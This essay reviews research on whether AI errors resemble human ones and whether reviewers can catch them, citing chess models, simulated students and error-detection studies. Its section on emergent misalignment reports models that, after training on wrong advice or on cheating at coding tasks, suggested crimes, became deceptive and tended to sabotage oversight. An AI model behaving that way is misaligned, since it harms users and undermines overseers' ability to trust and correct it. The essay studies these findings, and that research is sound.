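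On new games, the Maia models matched roughly 46 to 52% of human moves. Stockfish, a leading conventional program, matched 33 to 41%, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Each Maia model was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Chess sites usually make Stockfish beatable by limiting how far ahead it searches. Every version weakened this way still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, so a program can play as badly as a beginner without making the same mistakes.

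Later models predict human chess moves better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia matches 51.6%. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) gave a model the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock, and it matched 55.2% of moves on a different test. The clock time alone added 2.4 percentage points, which fits Schneier and Sanders's view that human errors depend partly on circumstances a reviewer can know about.

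Blunders remain the hardest moves to predict. The original Maia models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, though they nearly always beat Leela on both. Tarun Kumar S found that Otter predicts too few blunders and considers this a limit of all earlier models of human chess too. Most blunders are moves that few people would play in that position, so a model that outputs the most likely move usually misses them.

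In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one chess model only on players rated up to 1000 and another on players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose their likeliest move. If six of ten people find the good move in a position and the other four each blunder differently, a model that always plays the likeliest move will never blunder there. If six of the ten make the same blunder, the model will make it every time. Choosing moves in proportion to their probabilities would bring the rarer blunders back. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in their moves.

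Copying many people in this way therefore removes the mistakes only a few of them make and keeps the ones they share. In line with this, *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found most of the human biases it examined in Maia's moves, although Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards. Shared mistakes are also the ones a reviewer of the same strength is most likely to make.

### Whether a player of the same rating would notice

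Whether a chess mistake is humanlike depends on the player's rating, since a move that is common at 1100 may look absurd to someone rated 1900. But play at different levels overlaps a good deal. The Maia models for players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions.

Mistakes also don't disappear steadily as ratings rise. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) checked how often a model's probability for the correct move increased all the way up the rating scale. This happened in 1% of positions with the separate Maia models and in 27% with Maia-2, a single model for all ratings. Tang and colleagues count this as progress on the grounds that people improve steadily. But in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) found several common positions in which stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones,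 so a stronger reviewer won't be more reliable in every position.

None of these studies measured whether players of the same rating notice Maia's mistakes. A player who would have made the same move has little reason to reject it. But reviewing a move is easier in some ways than choosing one, because the reviewer has only one move to consider and can spend the time looking for the opponent's best reply. Reviewers might easily catch blunders that people make because they are short of time, but miss those that come from misunderstanding the position.

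The experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could show 1500-rated players a mixture of sound moves, Maia's blunders and equally serious blunders by a weakened Stockfish, then compare how often the players catch each kind of blunder. They could use full-strength Stockfish to determine which moves are blunders.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict where people blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network used the position, the players' ratings and the clock, and was right 71.7% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Another network predicted whether more than 10% of players had blundered in a common position, with 76.9% accuracy. A reviewer could use such a network to find the moves most likely to be blunders, whether made by a person or by a program that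 errs where people do.

### Simulated students

Trainee teachers and tutoring programs need pupils to practise on. A simulated pupil should have a misconception, meaning a wrong rule that it applies consistently, but otherwise solve problems normally. For example, it may multiply only the first term in a bracket, turning ax = b(cx + d) into ax = bcx + d.

In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to teach student errors to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They wrote a program that solves 16 types of linear equation step by step and can insert any of 20 documented student errors. They first trained the model on correct solutions until it got at least 90% of problems right. Then they trained copies of it on 100 to 3,200 solutions that all contained the same misconception.

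Training on a misconception also lowered accuracy on problems where the misconception doesn't apply. One misconception, adding where the student should multiply out a bracket, applies to only four of the 16 problem types. Accuracy on the other 12 fell from around 90% to 64.1% after 100 training examples and to 19.8% after 3,200. The table shows results for this misconception and two others.

| Taught error | Wrong examples | How often the model reproduced it | Correct answers overall |
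|---|---|---|---|
| 3(x + 2) becomes 3 + (x + 2) | 800 | 89.7% | 23.2% |
| Plus and minus swapped | 3,200 | 98.1% | 18.8% |
| 2(3 × 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 | 3,200 | 9.4% | 18.8% |

Swapping plus and minus applies to only two of the problem types, so most of the lost accuracy was on problems that the misconception should not have affected.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three small models and describes it as the models applying the misconception too widely. That can't be the whole explanation, because after 100 examples of the first error in the table, Sonkar and colleagues' model was already much worse at unrelated problems but reproduced the error less than 1% of the time. The model never really learned the third error, but its accuracy still collapsed. The scores don't show what the new wrong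 answers were, and some may have been answers that no student would give.

Adding correct solutions to the training data restored most of the lost accuracy. For the first error, 100 correct examples raised overall accuracy from 23.2% to 87.4%, and the model still reproduced the error more than 90% of the time. One correct example for every four wrong ones was often enough.

Those two figures can't come from the same set of answers. If the 16 problem types are equally common, a model that makes the error on 90% of the problems in four of them gets at least 22.5% of all problems wrong. Sonkar and colleagues presumably asked for the student's answer in one test and the correct answer in the other. If so, they taught the model to produce the error on request, which is easier to contain than an error it makes when asked for the correct answer.

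Liu and colleagues also trained models on ten misconceptions at once. These models learned the errors without losing accuracy when asked for correct solutions, and their overall accuracy rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish right from wrong reasoning. Learning the errors took hundreds of examples of each misconception. With only 80 of each, the models reliably learned just one of the ten.

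Including the steps of the solution was essential. When Liu and colleagues trained models on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the intended errors less than 30% of the time, however many examples they were trained on. A wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, because many different mistakes can lead to the same number.

A model that gives a student's wrong answer may still not respond to correction like a student. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) compared three kinds of feedback: a hint about the actual misconception, a hint about a different one, and a statement that the answer was wrong, with no hint. A student with a real misconception should benefit mainly from the first. The simulated students tended to drop the misconception after any of the three and work out the answer again. Prompting alone did little to fix this,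 but training models to change their answers selectively helped considerably.

This matters for safeguards that rely on questioning. If a simulated student gives the right answer immediately after being told only that its first answer was wrong, a reviewer can't conclude that the error was a careless slip, although a teacher might conclude that about a pupil. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) proposes training a second model alongside the simulated student to infer the misconception from the written work. This second model could be more useful to a reviewer than the simulated student.

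### Subtly and obviously wrong advice

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether it matters how obvious the errors are. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to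 notice. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 questions designed to bring out misbehaviour. Another model graded the responses for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts.

Training on either obviously or subtly wrong advice caused substantial misbehaviour in every field, while training on correct advice caused none. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wang and colleagues report that subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misbehaviour on average than obviously wrong advice.

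Even that small difference may partly come from the scoring. The grader classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent answers with new ones before scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, so this removed more of their output. The result is good evidence that training on subtle errors is no safer than training on obvious ones, but weak evidence that it is worse.

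Models trained on subtle errors were also less likely than those trained on obvious errors to recommend illegal acts or to joke. To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns. A pattern associated with toxic characters in fiction and online speech became more active in all the misaligned models. Training on obvious errors also tended to strengthen patterns associated with sarcasm, while training on subtle errors tended to strengthen one associated with understatement.

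Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the kinds who would give it. Artificially strengthening the toxic pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better, so the pattern seems to be part of the cause. A reviewer would probably notice a sarcastic villain sooner than an adviser who plays down a danger, but they did not test this with human reviewers.

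The model misbehaved mildly when only a quarter of the health answers it was trained on were subtly wrong and the rest were correct. When it was trained on code, three quarters of the examples had to be insecure before it misbehaved. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtlety, because the two datasets also differ in subject and in how the researchers made them.

For the model trained on insecure code, further training on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some other unwanted behaviours didn't fully return to their original levels.

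### Copying wrong answers and penalising odd ones

Schneier and Sanders proposed penalizing less intelligible mistakes more heavily. This differs from training a model to copy wrong answers, where the wrong answer is the target, because a correct answer still receives the highest reward, provided that the reward depends on ground truth.

We therefore can't predict what the penalty would do from the collapse in the simulated students' algebra. Training the simulated students rewarded a model for abandoning correct methods, and a modest number of correct examples undid most of the harm. A model trained with the penalty would get credit for correct answers throughout training.

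Emergent misalignment is harder to dismiss, because Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model began to misbehave on unrelated questions. It learned this from the grader's scores alone, without any wrong answers to copy. The proposed penalty could also train a model to give subtly wrong answers on purpose, if it gave too much partial credit for plausibility or if the reward depended only on a reviewer's impression. None of these experiments tested whether that would lead to wider misbehaviour.

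Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a reward based on impressions. They trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, raising their scores without solving the problems. These models did not misbehave on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

The findings about shared mistakes and solution steps seem more likely to apply to the penalty. Whoever judges whether a mistake is intelligible will probably be most lenient towards common human mistakes, which reviewers may also be prone to make. And if the penalty depends only on the final answer, it may make that answer more plausible without making the reasoning behind it more human.

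In chess, researchers could apply the penalty without human raters. Stockfish can measure how much a move worsens a player's position, and Maia can estimate how likely a player of a given rating is to make it. Training could then penalize a program more for an unlikely blunder than for an equally harmful but common one. To test Schneier and Sanders's proposal directly, researchers could compare how many blunders the program made, and how often players caught them, before and after the training.

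## Mistakes that fall where people expect them

The strongest argument for humanlike mistakes is that people can better predict where they will occur. Most reviewers don't have time to check every answer, so they check the ones they distrust. People who use an AI system without a reviewer have to guess earlier where it will fail, when they decide which tasks to give it. These guesses help only if the system tends to fail where people expect it to, and people form their expectations partly by watching it answer other questions.

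### How one answer changes what people expect

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. A person starts with a belief b(x | f), between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees the model's answer to another question, x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The difference between the two is how much that answer changed the person's belief.

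Vafa and colleagues measured this with an online survey. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small, fairly old language model, to find pairs more likely to change someone's mind, and used more of those. BERT became quite good at predicting whether a belief would change, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A formula that used only whether the model's answer was right scored 0.60.

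BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about color did little to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made a change more likely. This is sensible reasoning about a person, since someone who fails the basics will probably fail the advanced material too.

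Judging ability by what humans find easy or hard is less sensible for AI than for people, because a model that fails an easy task may still be good overall. In lab experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people judge AI this way and that it distorts their beliefs. They also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, people lost more trust in the AI when the answer was less like what a person would expect. Dreyfuss and Raux warn that making an AI seem more human can backfire by encouraging this habit.

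### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, easier calculus and multivariable calculus. She sees that the arithmetic model can't do calculus, so she gives it only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. She then sees the calculus model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do the easier calculus too, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets the 100 easier calculus questions wrong and the other 200 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the arithmetic model scores 100 and the calculus model scores 200 − 100c. The calculus model does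 better when c is below 1 and worse when c is above 1. At c = 5 it scores −300, even though it can answer everything the arithmetic model can.

To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction by

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's belief that it would, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers. Someone with these priorities should use the model only if b is at least α / (1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The table gives average scores for three of the eight models, rescaled so that a perfect score is 1.

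| Threshold for using the model | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%, but this reversal is fragile. At α = 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about answers that turned out to be wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392, so people would have thought a wrong answer from either model had a little over a 60% chance of being right. The averages come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap this small could be chance. The beliefs are also BERT's predictions, and the averages include questions that someone with a 99% threshold would never have given to the model.

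The argument that a better model can do worse is sound, but the evidence that GPT-4 did so is weak. The scores are stronger evidence that people's expectations gave them little warning about any of the eight models. In one example from the survey, respondents who saw Llama-2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a line of arithmetic, which it got wrong.

### Question difficulty as a guide to errors

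People would need less warning if models failed on hard questions and succeeded on easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether 32 models from 2020 to 2023 follow this pattern, including OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers used a survey to score every question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people that respondents expected to get it wrong. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covers refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

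Errors became more common as questions got harder in almost every model family and task, so Schneier and Sanders's impression of evenly spread errors doesn't hold within these tasks. But models still made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed at "Add 3913 and 92", though they succeeded when the same sum was written as "3913 + 92 =".

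Their measure of predictability, difficulty concordance, is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Many reviewers don't need a standard that strict. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and gets 25 of the easy ones and 250 of the hard ones wrong. A reviewer who checks only the hard answers looks at 250 of the 275 errors. The other 25 go unchecked, which may be acceptable for holiday planning but not for prescriptions.

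Later models also avoided questions less often. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, while later ones gave a plausible wrong answer. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and in most models it didn't rise much as questions got harder. The early avoidance often came from incompetence rather than restraint, but a reader could at least see that the question hadn't been answered.

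In a second survey, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing letters. Outside these cases, Zhou and colleagues found very few levels of difficulty at which people missed errors rarely enough to be safe. People recognized that hard questions were hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them. The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers 10 to 40% of the time, though that range may include correct answers they rejected. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might have done better.

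These results are dated, since none of the models used the long step-by-step reasoning that later became common. In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of the same problems in 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked the examples by hand, so the examples show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

For the models of 2025 and 2026, the evidence is mixed on whether they do better on the items that people find easier. They still did on Dutch word puzzles, but on the ARC grid puzzles their successes matched people's only loosely. A model's success on one task can also be a poor guide to its performance on a closely related one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but do badly at recognizing examples of it, which a person who understood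 the definition would find easy. None of these comparisons repeats the survey by Vafa and colleagues, who expected people's beliefs to change as they got to know the technology.

### Whether failures on easy tasks put people off

Experiments that compare people's reactions to different patterns of AI errors are still rare, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out. In one from April 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Each participant watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to a branching diagram with seven. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

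Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure how much they rely on the tool.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid only slightly less than those who had seen failures on hard ones, averaging 23 cents and 25 cents, and the gap was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more.

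The experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap of about 5 cents, so a large effect on average bids is unlikely. It could have missed a smaller one, because bids responded weakly even to the number of errors. Someone who expected the error rate in the demonstration to continue and didn't mind risk would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 after five. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions and doubted that they would do it well.

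Failures on easy tasks lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, possibly because they already expected it to make strange mistakes.

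For a reviewer, though, the average bid isn't the most useful measure, because it could stay the same even if people learned where to distrust the tool. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out. The comparison therefore shows only that easy failures didn't put people off the tool in general.

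Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether errors match people's prior expectations and how clearly people can see the pattern. Neither requires a system to be humanlike. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else, and people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

### Error patterns that people can learn

An older paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), tested whether people can learn an unfamiliar pattern from experience. Online workers played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI adviser called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that supplied the correct label but paid nothing.

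The workers could not judge the labels themselves, because the researchers had chosen at random which objects were defective. To make money, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever the object was a small circle. Because wrong labels looked exactly like right ones, the game isolates the effect of where mistakes fall unusually well.

Workers learned the patterns in Marvin's mistakes. One began by distrusting small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that the color didn't matter. Simple patterns were easier to learn, and workers earned more when Marvin failed on a single combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two. They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

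The consistency of Marvin's mistakes also mattered. If Marvin was always right outside the pattern, workers improved with practice even when it was wrong only 70% or 85% of the time inside it. When it was also wrong 15% of the time outside the pattern, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%. The pattern was harder to learn in that condition, but workers also had less to gain from learning it, because accepting a label outside the pattern earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, instead of 4.

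Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. The workers also found out immediately whether each decision was right, while someone reviewing legal summaries may never find out. Still, the experiment shows that people can use a predictable pattern of errors without being able to recognize individual errors. It also shows that the pattern needn't be humanlike, since people don't make mistakes specifically about small circles.

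Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. They also warn about updates, having found in related work that a more accurate version can make people and AI perform worse together if it fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. Users who spend dozens of rounds learning a model's error pattern benefit little if the next version changes it.

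### Teaching people the pattern

Developers could save users this trial and error by telling them where a model fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why an earlier attempt failed. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues had taught people about the failures of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2022, but the teaching did not make people more accurate when they answered test questions with the model's help.

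A failure pattern is worth teaching to users only if it covers a good share of the model's errors and the model fails often enough within it. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of questions that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. In a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. A better model may therefore give users fewer failure patterns to learn but also less warning of its errors, because most of them are scattered across groups of questions it usually gets right.

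They then repeated the teaching with 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, but used a different measure. Participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

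Participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some descriptions to questions those descriptions didn't fit. The study also had no untaught group for comparison, so part of the overall gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

A person may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still have no better answer. In three experiments, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found that describing an AI's behavior to people can help them work with it, but that the benefit depends on how obvious the failures already are and on whether people can correct them. Marvin's users could always correct its failures, because the button gave them the right label.

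### Predictable errors without more plausible ones

A model can become more predictable without its wrong answers looking any more convincing. Marvin's errors were predictable although their appearance never changed, and teaching users about a model can help them predict its errors without changing its answers. Developers can also train a model to decline when it is unsure, or to stop failing on easy questions, without rewarding plausible errors.

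Zhou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a training score that would reward a model for failing mainly on questions that people find hard and penalize wrong answers that people accept as correct. This penalty would discourage plausible mistakes, whereas Schneier and Sanders's penalty on unintelligible mistakes could encourage them. Applying either penalty requires knowing the correct answers.

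However, people are also worst at judging answers to hard questions, so an error can become harder to notice just by falling on a harder question. The table illustrates this with invented catch rates. At the start there are 100 errors, half on easy questions and half on hard ones. A reviewer who reads the answers catches 90% of the errors on easy questions and 40% of those on hard ones. Redoing the hard questions from scratch raises the catch rate on them to 80%.

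| What the reviewer does | Errors missed at the start | Missed if training corrects the easy errors | Missed if training moves the easy errors to hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every answer | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| Reads only the hard answers | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Redoes only the hard questions | 60 | 10 | 20 |

Correcting the errors on easy questions helps in every case. Moving them to hard questions makes things worse for a reviewer who reads every answer. It helps only a reviewer who wouldn't have checked the easy answers, and it helps much more if that reviewer redoes the hard questions instead of just reading the answers.

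An AI's success on easy questions may also change how much people check its answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raised the possibility that people will stop checking facts if AI is right often enough. A reviewer who skips the easy answers because they are safe still has to check the hard ones, where the remaining errors are.

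## Which errors human reviewers catch

The catch rates in the examples so far were invented, but researchers have measured real ones. Usually they plant errors in a text, a spreadsheet or an AI's answer and measure how often people find them. In the longest-running experiments, people check ordinary human work, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. Experiments with AI output are newer, and few compare one kind of error with another.

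### Misspellings and wrong words

A typing error can produce a nonword, such as "trcak" for "track", or the wrong word, such as "trial" for "trail". Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, had young adults read single sentences and say whether each contained a spelling error. A third of the sentences did. Readers caught 89% of the nonwords in one experiment and 81% of the wrong words in another, and they wrongly rejected only 2 to 4% of the correct sentences. Each experiment contained only one kind of misspelling, and readers learned after every sentence whether they had been right, so the gap between the two detection rates may be wider in ordinary text.

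Earlier studies that Schotter and colleagues review found similar differences among misspellings. Readers tend to miss the ones that are easiest to read as the intended word. When the intended word is "male", they miss "mail" more often than "mile". They also miss "grean" for "green" more often than "sleat" for "sleet", because "green" is more common than "sleet".

In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) used longer texts with several kinds of error. Twenty-four younger and 24 older adults proofread passages of about 350 words, each containing 24 errors.

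| Kind of error | Example | Found and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "graeter danger" | 76% |
| Grammar | "it plaster itself on the mountain" | 63% |
| Meaning | "this snow that is never building up" | 39% |

These figures leave out errors that people noticed but corrected badly, so the share they noticed may have been higher. Finding the errors was a large part of the difficulty, since participants corrected 83% of them when Shafto marked them in bold italics, compared with 59% when they were unmarked.

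No competent writer would explain the movement of glaciers by snow that never builds up, as the last example does. Yet readers found and corrected fewer than half of the errors of meaning, probably because each word was spelled correctly and the sentence was grammatical. A reader can spot a misspelling by looking at one word, but has to put several words together to see that a sentence is false. An error can therefore be absurd and still hard to notice, as Tao found with AI-generated proofs.

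### Spreadsheets and mistaken plans

Spreadsheet errors are harder to find than misspellings. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average catch rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In one experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% of them found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14.

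Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might expect. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students checked a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Students working alone caught 63% of the errors. The groups caught 83%, and most of the gain came from the hardest errors, according to *Compliance–Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006).

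If every error had been equally hard to find and the three students had worked independently, together they would have found 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The lower figure suggests that several members of a group missed the same errors, though discussion may also have led groups to reject some correct findings. If each student had a 90% chance of finding half of the errors and a 36% chance of finding the other half, the average would still be 63%, but three students would together find only 87%. A second or third reviewer adds least when all of them tend to miss the same errors. This could be a problem for people reviewing the work of AI trained to make humanlike mistakes, if it learns the ones that many people share.

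Error researchers, notably the psychologist James Reason, also distinguish slips from mistaken plans. Someone who means to add up column C but clicks on column D has made a slip. Someone who wrongly believes that a tax applies before the discount has a mistaken plan and may carry it out perfectly. People notice their slips more often because the result of a slip differs from what they intended, while a mistaken plan produces the result they expected. Panko, citing Reason and the researcher David Woods, adds that people rarely detect omissions, especially those that come from misreading the situation.

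This finding is mostly about people noticing their own errors. A reviewer didn't make the plan and may see at once that it is wrong, unless the reviewer has the same misconception. The finding therefore applies best to AI when the AI and its reviewer share a misunderstanding. In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of the errors people made in building a spreadsheet were logic errors, 31% were omissions and only 23% were mechanical errors, such as pointing to the wrong cell. An AI that copied this mix would make relatively few mechanical errors, which are the easiest to see.

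### Wrong labels on easy and hard items

An error can also be humanlike because it falls on a question that people find hard. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) directly tested how this affects catch rates. Participants saw 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each with a label saying which product it described, and said whether they agreed with the label.

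Ten of the sentences were easy, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood, and everyone in an earlier test had classified them correctly. Ten were difficult, and 70 to 80% of people had got them right. The last ten, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", were impossible to classify reliably, and people had done little better than guess. Three groups of 45 participants saw the same sentences with eight wrong labels. The wrong labels were on easy sentences for one group, difficult ones for another and impossible ones for the third.

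Papenmeier and colleagues report how often participants agreed with the labels in each set of ten, but not separately for right and wrong labels. Catch rates can be estimated by assuming that each group accepted the two right labels in its set as often as the other groups accepted right labels on the same sentences. For example, when eight of the ten labels on difficult sentences were wrong, participants accepted 5.8 labels. About 1.8 of those were presumably right, so participants accepted about 4 of the 8 wrong labels and caught the other 4.

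| Sentences with the wrong labels | Wrong labels caught (estimate) | Right labels on the same sentences that other groups rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0–1% |
| Difficult | 50% | 9–10% |
| Impossible | 36% | 20–22% |

Moving the errors from easy sentences to difficult ones therefore cut the catch rate by about half, although the labels looked no different. The invented figures of 90% and 40% for easy and hard questions were, if anything, slightly too close together. On the impossible sentences, participants could hardly tell right labels from wrong ones, and no reviewer could have done much better, because the text didn't contain the answer.

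Several participants said they accepted the label when in doubt. They didn't know whether a person or a program had chosen it, so this habit isn't specific to AI. Reviewers who notice a problem don't always reject the output. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a study of clinical notes in which experts noticed that suggested labels were inadequate but often accepted them because they had nothing better.

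### Omissions, contradictions and invented facts

Modern AI models often write out their reasoning, which gives a reviewer more to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws in that reasoning people notice. They gave a model 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short text, and had it explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then damaged some of the explanations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

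| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers didn't have to say what the error was, so some probably reported one without finding it. If 15.5% of readers would have reported an error in any explanation, the share who noticed the missing step was (39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5), or 28%. The same correction gives 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details.

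A contradiction or an invented detail appears on the page, but a reader can notice a missing step only by thinking of what should have been there. Park and colleagues concede that some readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they hadn't overlooked a flaw. People often leave out steps, so omissions are also humanlike in form. But the experiment didn't vary how humanlike the errors were, so it can't show whether this resemblance made the omissions harder to catch.

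When an explanation contained a contradiction, 14.5% of readers both missed it and reported high trust or agreement, compared with 27.5% when it contained an omission. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six AI models.

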